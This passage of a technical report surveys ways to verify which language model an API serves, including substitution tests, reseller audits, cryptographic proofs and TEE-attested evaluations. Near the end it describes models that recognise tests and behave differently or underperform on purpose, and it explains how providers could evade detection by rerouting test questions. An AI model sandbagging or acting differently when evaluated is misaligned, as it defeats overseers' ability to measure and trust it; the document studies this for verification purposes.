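$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad e_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{n}$$

For four prompts, perfectly even positions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a Cramér–von Mises statistic of 0.02, while 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.51.

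Zhu and colleagues tested for providers that send a random share of requests to a substitute. They averaged their test's power, meaning its chance of detecting the substitution, over every share from none to all. For 4-bit copies of three small models, the average was 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the MMD test with the same number of requests. Hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules were easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90. For 8-bit copies, the average was only 0.13 for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral. The MMD test did slightly better on Llama and Mistral, at 0.16 and 0.09, but both tests usually missed the substitution.

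The team also tried the test on public services, where it flagged Llama-3.2-3B at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, in over 95% of trials. The MMD test flagged Mistral-7B at a third host, Hugging Face, every time, because that service left out the space at the start of each answer. When the team put the space back, the rate fell to 21%. The missing space had not caused a false alarm in the rank-based test, which looks at how likely the words are and not at their position.

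Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows it. Such a provider could compute the same scores and use the real model to answer the prompts likely to expose a substitution.

### A random number between 1 and 100

Customers of closed models have no local copy, so they need a test that can take its reference answers from another API. Models are poor at choosing at random, and their biases differ. *One Token Is Enough* asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100, thirty times each. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

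*One Token Is Enough* used ten questions of this kind, on topics such as numbers, colours and animals, in four languages. The study tested 165 models through OpenRouter and cost $34.44. It measured the distance between two models on a scale from 0, for identical answer frequencies, to 1, for answers that never overlap. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

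A tester has to choose the distance at which to raise an alarm. When that distance was set to make both kinds of error equally common, the test with the full set of questions wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight questions and about 120 answers, the error rate was 10.6%.

Those results compare a model with itself on the same mix of hosts. When the reference came from a different host, the chance that a genuine model would look closer to its reference than an impostor would fell from 97% to 88%. In ten of 34 cases, two hosts of the same model were as far apart as some pairs of different models. The study lists innocent explanations for such differences, such as updated weights or permitted quantization. It didn't run a controlled test on quantized copies, so we don't know how reliably the method would detect one.

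A similar test works much better on current models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five multiple-choice questions, 50 times each. They compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the developer's own API, or from their own machines for two open models. Each question gets its own p-value, $p_j$, and a formula called the Cauchy combination joins the five:

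$$T = \frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12 - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

This lets one informative question produce a small combined p-value even when the other four are uninformative. If four p-values are 0.5 and the fifth is 0.001, the four add nothing to $T$, which is about 64, and the combined p-value is 0.005.

The team tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, and even there the evidence of substitution was clearly stronger than for honest services. For the four advertised models the team examined more closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. Each check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time cost of 6 to 96 cents for the reference answers.

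All 16 were different models, though, not compressed copies of one another. The test also flagged some services that ran the right model with slightly different settings. The team turned off the models' reasoning where it could, as *One Token Is Enough* did, so a reseller that substituted a cheaper model only for requests with reasoning would pass both tests.

### Mixing in a second model

A provider can make every test harder by using the substitute for only some requests. Suppose the advertised model says "Yes" to a question 70% of the time and the substitute 60%. If a random share $f$ of the answers comes from the substitute, the service says "Yes" with probability

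$$0.7(1-f) + 0.6f = 0.7 - 0.1f$$

so the difference from the advertised model shrinks in proportion to $f$. The random error in a measured frequency shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers. To detect a difference one-tenth as large, a customer therefore needs $10^2$, or 100, times as many answers. If $d$ is the difference under full substitution and $p$ the advertised model's frequency, the number needed is roughly

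$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,p(1-p)}{(fd)^2}$$

The 7.84 comes from allowing 5% false alarms and asking for 80% power. The formula assumes that the customer knows $p$ exactly.

| Share from the substitute | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 165 |
| 50% | 660 |
| 10% | 16,500 |
| 1% | 1,650,000 |

The MMD follows the same rule. It is a squared distance, so a 10% mixture has only 1% of the MMD of full substitution.

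The rule applies when both models can give the same answers. If the substitute always answered 42 and the advertised model never did, a single 42 would reveal the substitution, and 29 answers would give a 95% chance of detecting a substitute that handled 10% of requests. Such questions are useful, but to find one, a tester would have to know which substitute to expect.

By this scaling, a check of Claude Sonnet 5.5 would grow from 250 requests to 25,000, and its cost would rise from a few cents to about $4.80, which is still affordable. The stored set of reference answers would also have to grow, because its random error would otherwise hide the difference.

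Small differences caused by chips and software, rather than by substitution, are a harder problem. In the rank-based test, moving the same model to another type of chip raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials, close to the intended false-alarm rate of 5%. A test large enough to detect a 1% mixture could easily detect the effects of chips and software too, and would then fail honest services. If the tester allows for those effects, a provider can hide a little substitution within the allowance.

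Miao and colleagues also estimate the share. If the official API answers "7" to some question 60% of the time, a suspected substitute 20% and the reseller 50%, the best estimate is

$$\frac{60-50}{60-20} = 25\%$$

Their method does this for all five questions together and picks the substitute that fits best. It was accurate in simulations, which assumed that the reseller used one substitute for a fixed share of requests and that the tester had reference answers from that substitute.

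### The Berkeley audit

Cai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, give the most sceptical assessment of outside tests, concluding that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". They tested existing detection methods against a provider that tries to evade them by serving a quantized copy, by randomly sending some requests to a substitute model, or by recognising test questions and sending those to the real model.

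According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of the results, a classifier trained to recognise models by their writing style failed to identify quantized copies. This is unsurprising, since a quantized model has the same writing habits as the original. Asking a model to identify itself did not reveal a substitute of a different size, version or precision, and a provider could also put the expected name in the system prompt.

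Random mixing weakens statistical tests of the text, for the reason shown in the arithmetic above. Cai and colleagues found that these tests need many queries and still fail to detect subtle substitutions.

Rerouting is even harder to detect, because if the provider sends every test question to the real model, the test contains no substituted answers, however many questions the customer asks. Public benchmarks are the easiest tests to reroute, since their questions are known in advance. They can also miss a substitution that the provider makes no effort to hide, because different models can score similarly. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

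Log-probabilities look more promising, because they reveal a change in the model even when the chosen word stays the same. They can work well on a known machine, but in production they also shift slightly with the chip, the software and the batch, none of which the customer knows. Suppose a local copy gives a token a probability of 73.1%, and the service reports 72.8%. The service could be running an 8-bit copy or using a different chip. Any limit loose enough to pass honest services would also pass quantized copies, so Cai and colleagues recommend attested hardware, which they found to add only modest overhead.

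The Berkeley verdict of "fundamentally unreliable" is too broad in light of the later results. Miao and colleagues detected nearly every full substitution among 16 current models for a few cents, so their method is reliable enough to catch a reseller that swaps one model for another and takes no precautions. The Berkeley verdict is still correct for 8-bit copies, small mixtures and rerouting.

### Audits of unofficial resellers

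Zhang and colleagues ran outside tests on three of the 17 undocumented resellers they had identified in academic papers. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each reseller, 24 endpoints in all, and used the companies' own APIs as the reference. Their main tool was LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the closest match in a database of models.

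Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but less closely than the official API did. Two resellers' GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and one reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B. Two resellers sold DeepSeek's reasoning model, but the answers resembled those of its cheaper non-reasoning counterpart.

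In four of the eleven cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which cost-cutting doesn't obviously explain. The reseller may have routed requests that way for convenience, or LLMmap may have misidentified closely related models. Zhang and colleagues call the matches evidence consistent with substitution, not proof of it.

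To find out how often their tools go wrong, they built six endpoints, three honest and three that served a substitute model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. Model equality testing had a similar false alarm rate, 4.7%, but missed 18.7% of the substitutions. All three substitutes were different models or versions, so the test didn't measure how often the tools miss quantized copies.

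The result also depends on which questions are asked. Model equality testing rejected 11 of the 24 reseller endpoints on competition mathematics and 16 on the science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed at all three resellers on the mathematics but failed at one of them on the science.

The most troubling result is that a reseller's endpoint can pass an identity check and still perform much worse than the official API. LLMmap identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet each reseller's endpoint scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's API. On a legal test, the resellers' endpoints scored at least 40 points lower than Google's API. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

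These findings cover three resellers over a limited period. Four of the 17 have since closed, and a reseller could change its model after passing a test.

### What remains possible for closed models

If the weights are secret, a customer can compare a service only with another service or with its own past.

The first comparison works well for testing resellers, because the developer's API can supply the reference answers. But many people use resellers because they can't reach that API. OpenAI, for example, doesn't serve China, Russia or Iran directly. Someone else would have to collect the reference answers and publish the counts, which fit in a small file that is easy to share. But if the questions are published too, a reseller could recognize them and send only those to the real model. *One Token Is Enough* suggests rewording the questions for each test, but doesn't check whether a model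 answers the reworded versions in the same proportions.

For the second comparison, a customer saves a set of answers when it starts using a model and repeats the same questions later. Gao and colleagues propose this use of their test, with the earlier answers as the reference. A researcher could run the questions before and after an experiment to check that the model hadn't noticeably changed in between. The test can't establish what the provider was serving at the start, so it won't detect a cheaper model substituted from the first day.

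An alarm shows only that something has changed. The provider might have replaced the weights, edited a hidden prompt, connected the model to a search tool or moved it to new chips. Customers may want to know about any of these, but only some would break the provider's promise.

### How much weight can a test result bear?

The tests cost cents, need nobody's permission and can run every week. Several customers can test the same service independently, which makes the testers harder to single out. The rank-based test can use ordinary questions that each appear only once, so a provider trying to hide a substitute model from it would have to guess which requests to answer with the advertised model, and would save less money as it answered more of them that way.

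A single alarm can still easily be false, because honest services usually outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 endpoints use a substitute model, and that a test misses 10% of the substitutes and wrongly flags 10% of the honest endpoints, which is about the error rate of the 120-answer version of *One Token Is Enough*. The test will flag 45 dishonest endpoints and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged endpoints will be honest. Repeating the test removes errors due to chance, but not those caused by a host's unusual chips or settings.

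Passing means only that the test found no difference on the questions asked, at that time and with that number of answers. No outside test can prove which model gave a particular answer that a researcher wants to quote, because two different models can give a customer identical records.

The tests provide stronger evidence when the provider signs its answers, because the provider can then no longer blame the tester or a reseller for the difference. The tester would also have to publish the full list of requests in advance, because otherwise it could ask 1,000 questions and report only the 250 most damaging answers.

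## Does proving which model ran prove how it behaves?

A proof of inference shows only that an output follows from the committed weights and a given input. An auditor using *NanoZK* (2026), a proof system for language models, accepts an output if the proof of every layer matches the commitment, regardless of the output's content. If a model answers that 91 is prime, the provider can prove that the model produced that answer as easily as it could for the correct one. The provider can also prove that the model wrote dangerous instructions, or that it gave an answer it would give only once in fifty attempts.

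Behaviour also depends on the system prompt, filters, tools and routing, and a commitment to the weights alone covers none of these.

### Linking a test result to later answers

A model's identity is evidence about its behaviour once someone has tested that model. The evaluator includes the model commitment in the report, and the provider later proves that its answers came from the model with that commitment. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how an auditor or user could use verifiable inference this way to check whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version for which their results no longer hold.

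Suppose an evaluator draws 500 harmful requests at random from a large collection and sends them to a model. The model complies with five of them, a failure rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The evaluator publishes this result with commitments to the weights ($C_W$) and the system prompt ($C_P$). If a customer later receives an answer with a proof that verifies against both commitments, the customer knows that the tested weights and prompt produced it.

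A month later the provider adds a sentence to the prompt: "Users are verified security professionals, so answer in full." The weights stay the same, so proofs against $C_W$ still pass, and a customer who checks only $C_W$ will keep relying on the 1% figure. A customer who also checks $C_P$ will see that the prompt has changed and that the result no longer applies. If the evaluator repeats the test, the model might now comply with 60 of the 500 requests, or 12%. The customer couldn't have learned this from the mismatch, because it would have looked the same if the provider had only corrected a spelling mistake.

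| What the provider serves | Matches $C_W$ | Matches $C_P$ | Does the 1% result apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested weights and prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, for requests like those in the test |
| The tested weights with the new prompt | Yes | No | Not until somebody repeats the test |
| A quantized copy with the tested prompt | No | Yes | Not until somebody tests the copy |
| The tested weights and prompt, but without the filter that was on during the test | Yes | Yes | No |

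The missing filter goes unnoticed because neither commitment covers it. An evaluator therefore has to decide what else to fix along with the weights. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to evaluating and serving these models, lists what to record before a test: the tokenizer, the message template, the full prompt, the serving software's version and number format, the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, the output limit and the stopping rules. Any of these can change a score even if the weights stay the same. For instance, a lower output limit can cut off a model's reasoning before it reaches an answer.

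An evaluator could put a hash of the whole record in the report, but the result would then stop applying after any small change. API customers also write their own system prompts, so hardly any of them use the exact configuration the evaluator tested. Testing a model under several typical prompts and publishing the worst result would help, although an unusual prompt could still produce a worse one.

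*Silent Updates* (2026) examined whether nine companies that serve their own models link the model identifier their API returns to the version in the safety report and the content policy for that version. None offered a complete link that outsiders could verify. Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated, but outsiders can't confirm that the API serves that version. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the same problem arises when customers reach a closed model through another company, such as OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure.

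With such a link, a proof would have failed on the first answer after the intruder at Prime Intellect replaced the DeepSeek weights.

### Proofs of benchmark scores

All of this assumes that the evaluator is honest and tested the right model. Many published scores come from the model's developer, who could invent a number or test a better model than the one it sells. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the developer prove the score. The developer makes a proof of inference for every test question, and all the proofs contain the same hash of the weights. If a customer later doubts an answer from the service, they can challenge the developer to prove that weights with the same hash produced it.

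The developer can publish all the individual proofs, which reveal the model's answers, or prove only the total score. Publishing the individual proofs lets outsiders calculate other statistics from the same test. They might discover, for example, that a face recognition system with a good overall score works badly for some groups of people. Proving only the total score hides such differences, but it protects the answers from competitors who might train a copy of the model on them.

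In 2024 the method was far too slow for useful language models. Proving a single token from a version of nanoGPT with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219 GB key. At that speed, proving 500 one-token answers one at a time would take 16 days.

Later work has reduced the time and changed the order of events. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can train its model on them and then honestly prove a high score. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prevent this as follows:

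1. The auditor chooses how to calculate the score and what range is acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer proves the score that the committed weights get on those texts.

The score measures how probable the model finds a given text. For a safety test, the auditor could pair each harmful request $x_i$ with a refusal $y_i$ and calculate

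$$v = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If the model gives one refusal a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5, $v$ is about 0.80, and a lower value means the refusals are more likely. $v$ is convenient to prove because one pass through the model gives all the probabilities, but it is a less direct measure than reading the model's own answers. A model that refuses in different words would get a poor score, and one that assigns these refusals a fairly high probability could still comply some of the time.

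For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds per 512-token text on an A100 chip. A 13-billion-parameter model takes 131 seconds per text, so 500 texts would take about 18 hours. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. They calculated these times by adding up measurements of separate operations on synthetic data, without running a real benchmark from start to finish. They also caution against treating a certificate for one property as a broader guarantee of a model's safety.

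### Benchmarks inside a TEE

An auditor may want to keep its questions secret, and a developer may want to keep its weights secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which both sides send their secrets, encrypted, into a TEE whose software the chip has certified. The program in the TEE runs the benchmark and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code to the result. When a customer later uses the model in another TEE, the program there checks that the model's hash matches the audit. Each answer then comes with a certificate that names the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

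The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B in a TEE on Amazon's cloud, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases on a set of user conversations. The third benchmark tested summarisation. The TEE had no GPU, so the model generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU.

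Schnabl and colleagues give the extra cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure matches their results for an ordinary processor without a TEE. In the TEE, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on the GPU. The researchers expect a version with a suitable GPU to cost about five times as much as normal inference.

Large models may not fit in a TEE, so the protocol lets the developer have a quantized copy audited, with a certificate that the copy came from the full model. Customers may then accept the copy's score as an approximation of the full model's, but the certificate doesn't show that the two behave alike. In these tests, the 16-bit version scored 58.9% on MMLU, 7.5 points above the quantized copy, although part of the gap came from different limits on input length.

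*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel processors with an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode, which avoids much of the slowdown. It produces one certificate for an evaluation and another for a conversation, both covering the model and the tokenizer. The evaluation certificate also covers the test questions and the score, while the conversation certificate covers the latest question, the answer and the earlier messages. Both contain the same model hash, so a customer can link a conversation to the evaluation.

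Large datasets stay on a disk outside the TEE, where an intruder could change a record after the program has hashed the file. The program therefore hashes each record as it reads it and multiplies the hashes together. Training programs read records in random order, but the order doesn't affect the product. For example, if three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 2 and the arithmetic is modulo 7, the product is always 2. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so swapping two records changes the product.

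Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11% overhead for common operations. They compared their system with a machine whose confidential features were already on, so the figure excludes the overhead of those features. When the data stayed on disk, preprocessing a dataset took 60% longer and calculating its statistics took 74% longer. They used models with at most 8 billion parameters. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, today's confidential computing usually can't handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

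### Proof-of-Guardrail

Some developers build agents, programs that let a model use tools and act for a user, and claim to run a safety filter around them. A user can't see whether the filter is on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, have a chip certify that it is:

1. The developer loads a program containing a public, open-source filter into a TEE, and the chip measures it.
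2. The program then loads the developer's private agent and passes its inputs, outputs and tool calls through the filter.
3. After each answer, the chip signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the answer.
4. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the signed one.

The developer doesn't have to reveal the agent. The filter also doesn't need a new audit when the agent changes, which is an advantage over certifying a benchmark score.

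The team tested the design on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with one filter for harmful content and another that checks facts on the web. They simulated a developer who changed a line of the filter, altered a byte of the certificate or edited the answer, and the check detected all three. Running in the TEE made answers and filtering 34% slower on average, with a range of 25% to 38%, and each certificate took another tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, mainly because all the software has to fit in memory.

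Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the certificate as proof of safety. Both filters made mistakes in the researchers' tests. A malicious developer can study the public code to find harmful text that the filter lets through. A financial news agent could then give false advice with a valid certificate. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the filter altogether, so the researchers suggest limiting the private part to prompts that can't run as code.

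The prototype has two further gaps. Its content filter uses a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to check whether a text is safe, and accesses it through OpenRouter. The certificate shows that the program requested a safety check, but not which model performed it, so the user again has to trust an API's unverified model label. The second gap is in the version for the chat service Telegram, where the signed hash covers only the answer. In the team's example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token and the agent answers "No". Someone could present that answer, with its genuine certificate, as the reply to a different question.

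### From the test to the service

Even an authentic score for the right model supports only a limited conclusion about the service. Every test is finite. If the 2.4% of toxic answers in the Attestable Audits prototype came from 500 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.2% to 4.2%. If a model passed all 500, the largest failure rate $p$ still compatible with that result, at the same confidence, would satisfy

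$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05$$

which gives about 0.6%. A service that received a million such requests could then produce up to 6,000 failures. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million tests without a single failure. Cryptography can't reduce that number, although faster proofs would make large tests more affordable.

Attestation can help against selective reporting if a public log records every audit when it starts. In the Attestable Audits experiments, three runs of the same 4-bit model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU, mostly because of random sampling. A developer that could repeat an audit in private could publish only the best run, with a genuine certificate. The log would reveal the unpublished runs.

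The confidence interval is also valid only for requests like those in the test. Real users write in other languages, hold long conversations and upload files, and attackers look for whatever the evaluator left out. A proof establishes which questions the evaluator asked, so others can judge how well they represent real use, but it doesn't make them more representative. South and colleagues acknowledge that a certified evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself.

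Proofs against one commitment prevent a provider from sending test questions it recognises to a better model, provided that customers' ordinary answers are proved against the same commitment. Cryptography does not address cheating by the model itself, which may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose that its weights make it refuse harmful requests worded like tidy benchmark questions but comply with the same requests in a messy real conversation. The model would pass the test, and every later proof would be valid against the same commitment, because the same weights produced both kinds of behaviour. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that intentionally underperform during evaluations, which would make a certified capability score too low.

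Developers check a model's text for signs that it recognises a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam states that it is being tested in safety evaluations and in ordinary use. The rates were similar, except on the evaluation of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. This comparison can identify unrealistic tests, but the report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Keeping the questions secret until the developer has committed to the weights doesn't solve this, because the model can recognise new questions as a test from their style.

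An auditor can avoid artificial tests by judging real answers, drawn at random from the service's traffic and proved to come from the committed model and prompt. Ordinary users wrote the requests, so there is no test for the model to detect. However, the auditor would have to read private conversations or run a grading program on them inside a TEE, and would find a failure only after the answer had reached a user.

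## Why would a provider offer attestation, and who could require it?

Strong evidence of a model's identity always takes work from the provider, so customers will get it only if providers want to supply it or someone requires them to. Zhou and colleagues conclude that protections inside the serving system depend on the provider's incentives. They advise researchers who want to help customers either to work on top of existing APIs or to design ways for providers to prove their own behaviour.

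### What a provider gains

An honest provider gains most from attestation when customers doubt it. Suppose a customer values a month's access to the advertised model at $10 and access to a cheap substitute at $4. If the customer sees a 50% chance of substitution, they will pay up to $7, so proof would let an honest provider charge up to $3 more. If they see only a 2% chance, they will already pay up to $9.88, and proof is worth at most 12 cents. This may be one reason companies that have built their business on attestation, such as Phala and NEAR AI, are less well known than the big laboratories.

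Large providers have a stronger reason to want attestation for internal use. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that it can protect a developer's models from insiders and from tampering during deployment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the post that introduced FlashProve, also lists internal security among the uses. But a provider can run these checks without telling customers. Google's Private AI Compute, according to a technical brief that noze quotes, gives a machine its credentials only after checking its attestation against "internal reference values". This can keep a tampered machine out of the service, but customers without those values can't repeat the check.

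Resellers give providers a reason to offer customers attestation. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) lists people who buy through an intermediary among those who would want proof that they are getting the model they paid for. A provider has an interest in helping them if a reseller sells someone else's cheap model under the provider's name. Signed receipts would help these customers almost for free, so resellers are a better argument for receipts than for mathematical proofs.

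Business customers may want more assurance. A company might evaluate a model for particular tasks before letting employees use it, and Ticong notes that the service could later deliver a version that behaves differently. A bank that spent months approving one version would have good reason to pay for evidence that it still gets that version. Ticong suggests that platforms offering models from many developers, such as Microsoft Foundry, could also use independent verification.

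Some customers would also like to show the evidence to others. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* gives the example of a software company that proves a particular advanced cybersecurity model examined its code. A provider could charge extra for this, because the proof makes the customer's product easier to sell. The proof would identify the model that wrote the review, but buyers of the software should still be careful, because the software company chose which code to submit and could have asked for ten reviews and shown only the most favorable one.

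Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says good practices can also spread through recruiting. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few recruits do so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. Attestation could spread this way only if enough recruits or customers cared about it, and most customers have probably never heard of it.

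### What a provider stands to lose

Mathematical proofs take a lot of computation. FlashProve needs about 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary prompt processing, and Enter.co's *FlashProve* concludes that the system is still a laboratory tool. But computing time can't be the whole explanation for the lack of attestation, because a signature takes only about half a millisecond and providers could have offered signed receipts years ago.

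Attestation also discloses things a provider may prefer to keep private. FlashProve hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture. Even if a commitment reveals nothing about the weights, competitors and customers can see when the provider has changed them, because the commitment changes too. Customers might then ask what changed, or insist on repeating their tests. OpenAI's system_fingerprint field gave customers a much vaguer signal of the same kind, and OpenAI has since deprecated it.

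A provider that has promised a fixed model also has less room to adjust its service. It can still group requests differently or buy new chips if its proofs tolerate small numerical differences. It can't move busy-hour traffic to a quantized copy without publishing a second commitment. It also couldn't quietly weaken answers to certain requests, as Anthropic briefly planned in June 2026. Proofs covering the weights, the prompt and the intermediate values would have failed on those answers. A provider that prefers invisible safeguards will see attestation as a constraint on its safety work as well as on its costs.

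Lawyers may also object, because proof that the provider's model wrote a harmful answer would strengthen a lawsuit over it. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they follow new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But attestation could also make it easier for the provider to defend itself against a claim based on an answer that was forged or that a reseller had altered.

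The risk of liability also makes a provider's statement more credible. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article about Anthropic's stock market listing, doubts much of what the company says about slowing down. But it accepts that Anthropic postponed a training run, because the company said so in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A signed model commitment could work the same way. Customers can believe it more readily than a label because the company has more to lose if it is false, though that risk may also make a cautious company unwilling to sign.

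### What the large laboratories have done

Anthropic publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference. AViD Workshop 2026 quotes Anthropic describing this as a way of "signing" outputs so that people can attribute them to specific weights. FlashProve fits that description, although Anthropic demonstrated it on Meta's model, not Claude. Ticong adds that Anthropic had earlier explored a different verification method in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its plans for safety work.

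Reports differ on whether there are plans to use FlashProve. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic and other laboratories currently have no plans to use it. Mint says only that Anthropic has yet to reveal any plans, and Ticong says that the company has announced no integration into its commercial Claude services. Mint's and Ticong's claims are safer, since a company can have plans it hasn't announced.

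Anthropic calls FlashProve intermediate progress and has invited outside researchers to evaluate and improve it. Enter.co sees the open-source release as a sign that Anthropic cares more about having a standard than controlling it. That may be right, but the code is labeled an unmaintained research artifact in its repository, so other companies are unlikely to build a standard on it.

Google's and OpenAI's closest products, Private AI Compute and Private Inference, exist to protect users' data. Anthropic presented its work on attested hardware as a way to secure weights and user data. In its proposals for regulation, OpenAI asks for testing standards, independent audits and incident reporting, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a commentary on the events of September 2026. Such audits would examine how a company tests and secures its models. They would help a customer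 identify the model behind an answer only if the auditor also checked which models the company serves.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five rules for American law. According to InfoCom's summary, they include risk assessments for internal training and use, mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones, and the government could block training or deployment if safeguards fell behind. None of these rules, as summarised, would require a provider to prove to customers which model answered them.

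### What do standards and laws require?

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, clause by clause, with the security goals of a model service:

- the OWASP Top 10, a list of the main security risks in applications built on language models
- MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems
- the Cloud Security Alliance's guides to threats and testing
- the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute
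- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI
- the EU's AI Act
- China's rules and national standard for generative AI services

None of them obliges a provider to let customers check which model answered them or whether the token count on the bill is right.

Several security frameworks and legal rules come close to addressing model substitution. OWASP and ATLAS cover the supply chain, including the risk that a provider unknowingly loads a malicious model. Those categories protect the provider from its suppliers, not the customer from a provider or reseller that substitutes a different model. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist tampering with their training data and pretrained components, which also concerns outside attackers. Article 50 requires a machine-readable mark on synthetic content. The mark shows that a machine wrote the text, but a cheap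 substitute can add it as easily as the advertised model can.

A provider that sells one model and delivers another may be breaking its contract or misleading consumers, but a customer can hardly enforce a promise without some way to find out that the provider has broken it.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model and to request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission could try to use this power to obtain a model commitment, but the article doesn't mention one. If it tested a model only through the API, it couldn't tell whether the public was getting the same model.

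California's governor signed two bills in September 2026 that AI Central describes as the first state framework for independent AI auditing. OpenAI had dropped its opposition to four Californian bills the day before. US senators were also drafting a federal bill that would require developers to minimise catastrophic risks and submit to federal assessments. Later that month, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press describes it as a form of self-policing. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

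Audits make attestation more useful, but requiring providers to undergo an audit doesn't oblige them to link the results to later answers. Zhou and colleagues propose logs that record which model, configuration and policy produced each output, with some way to disclose them to customers and regulators while protecting privacy. Customers with complaints and regulators checking compliance could then use the same records.

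### Four ways to require it

Customers, industry bodies, auditors and legislators could each ask for different evidence.

| Route | What it could make a provider supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Signed receipts, exact version names, notice of changes, certificates for a dedicated deployment, proofs on demand | Protects only customers with enough bargaining power |
| Industry standards | Common formats for receipts, commitments and certificates, so that one program can check every provider | Nobody has to adopt them |
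| Audit duties | A commitment in each audit report, and access to weights, seeds and hidden prompts for replay | Customers must trust the auditor, and an audit may happen only once a year |
| Legislation | Published commitments for every model served to the public, records kept for a fixed period, and penalties for false ones | Slow to pass, and costly for small companies if the rules prescribe the wrong method |

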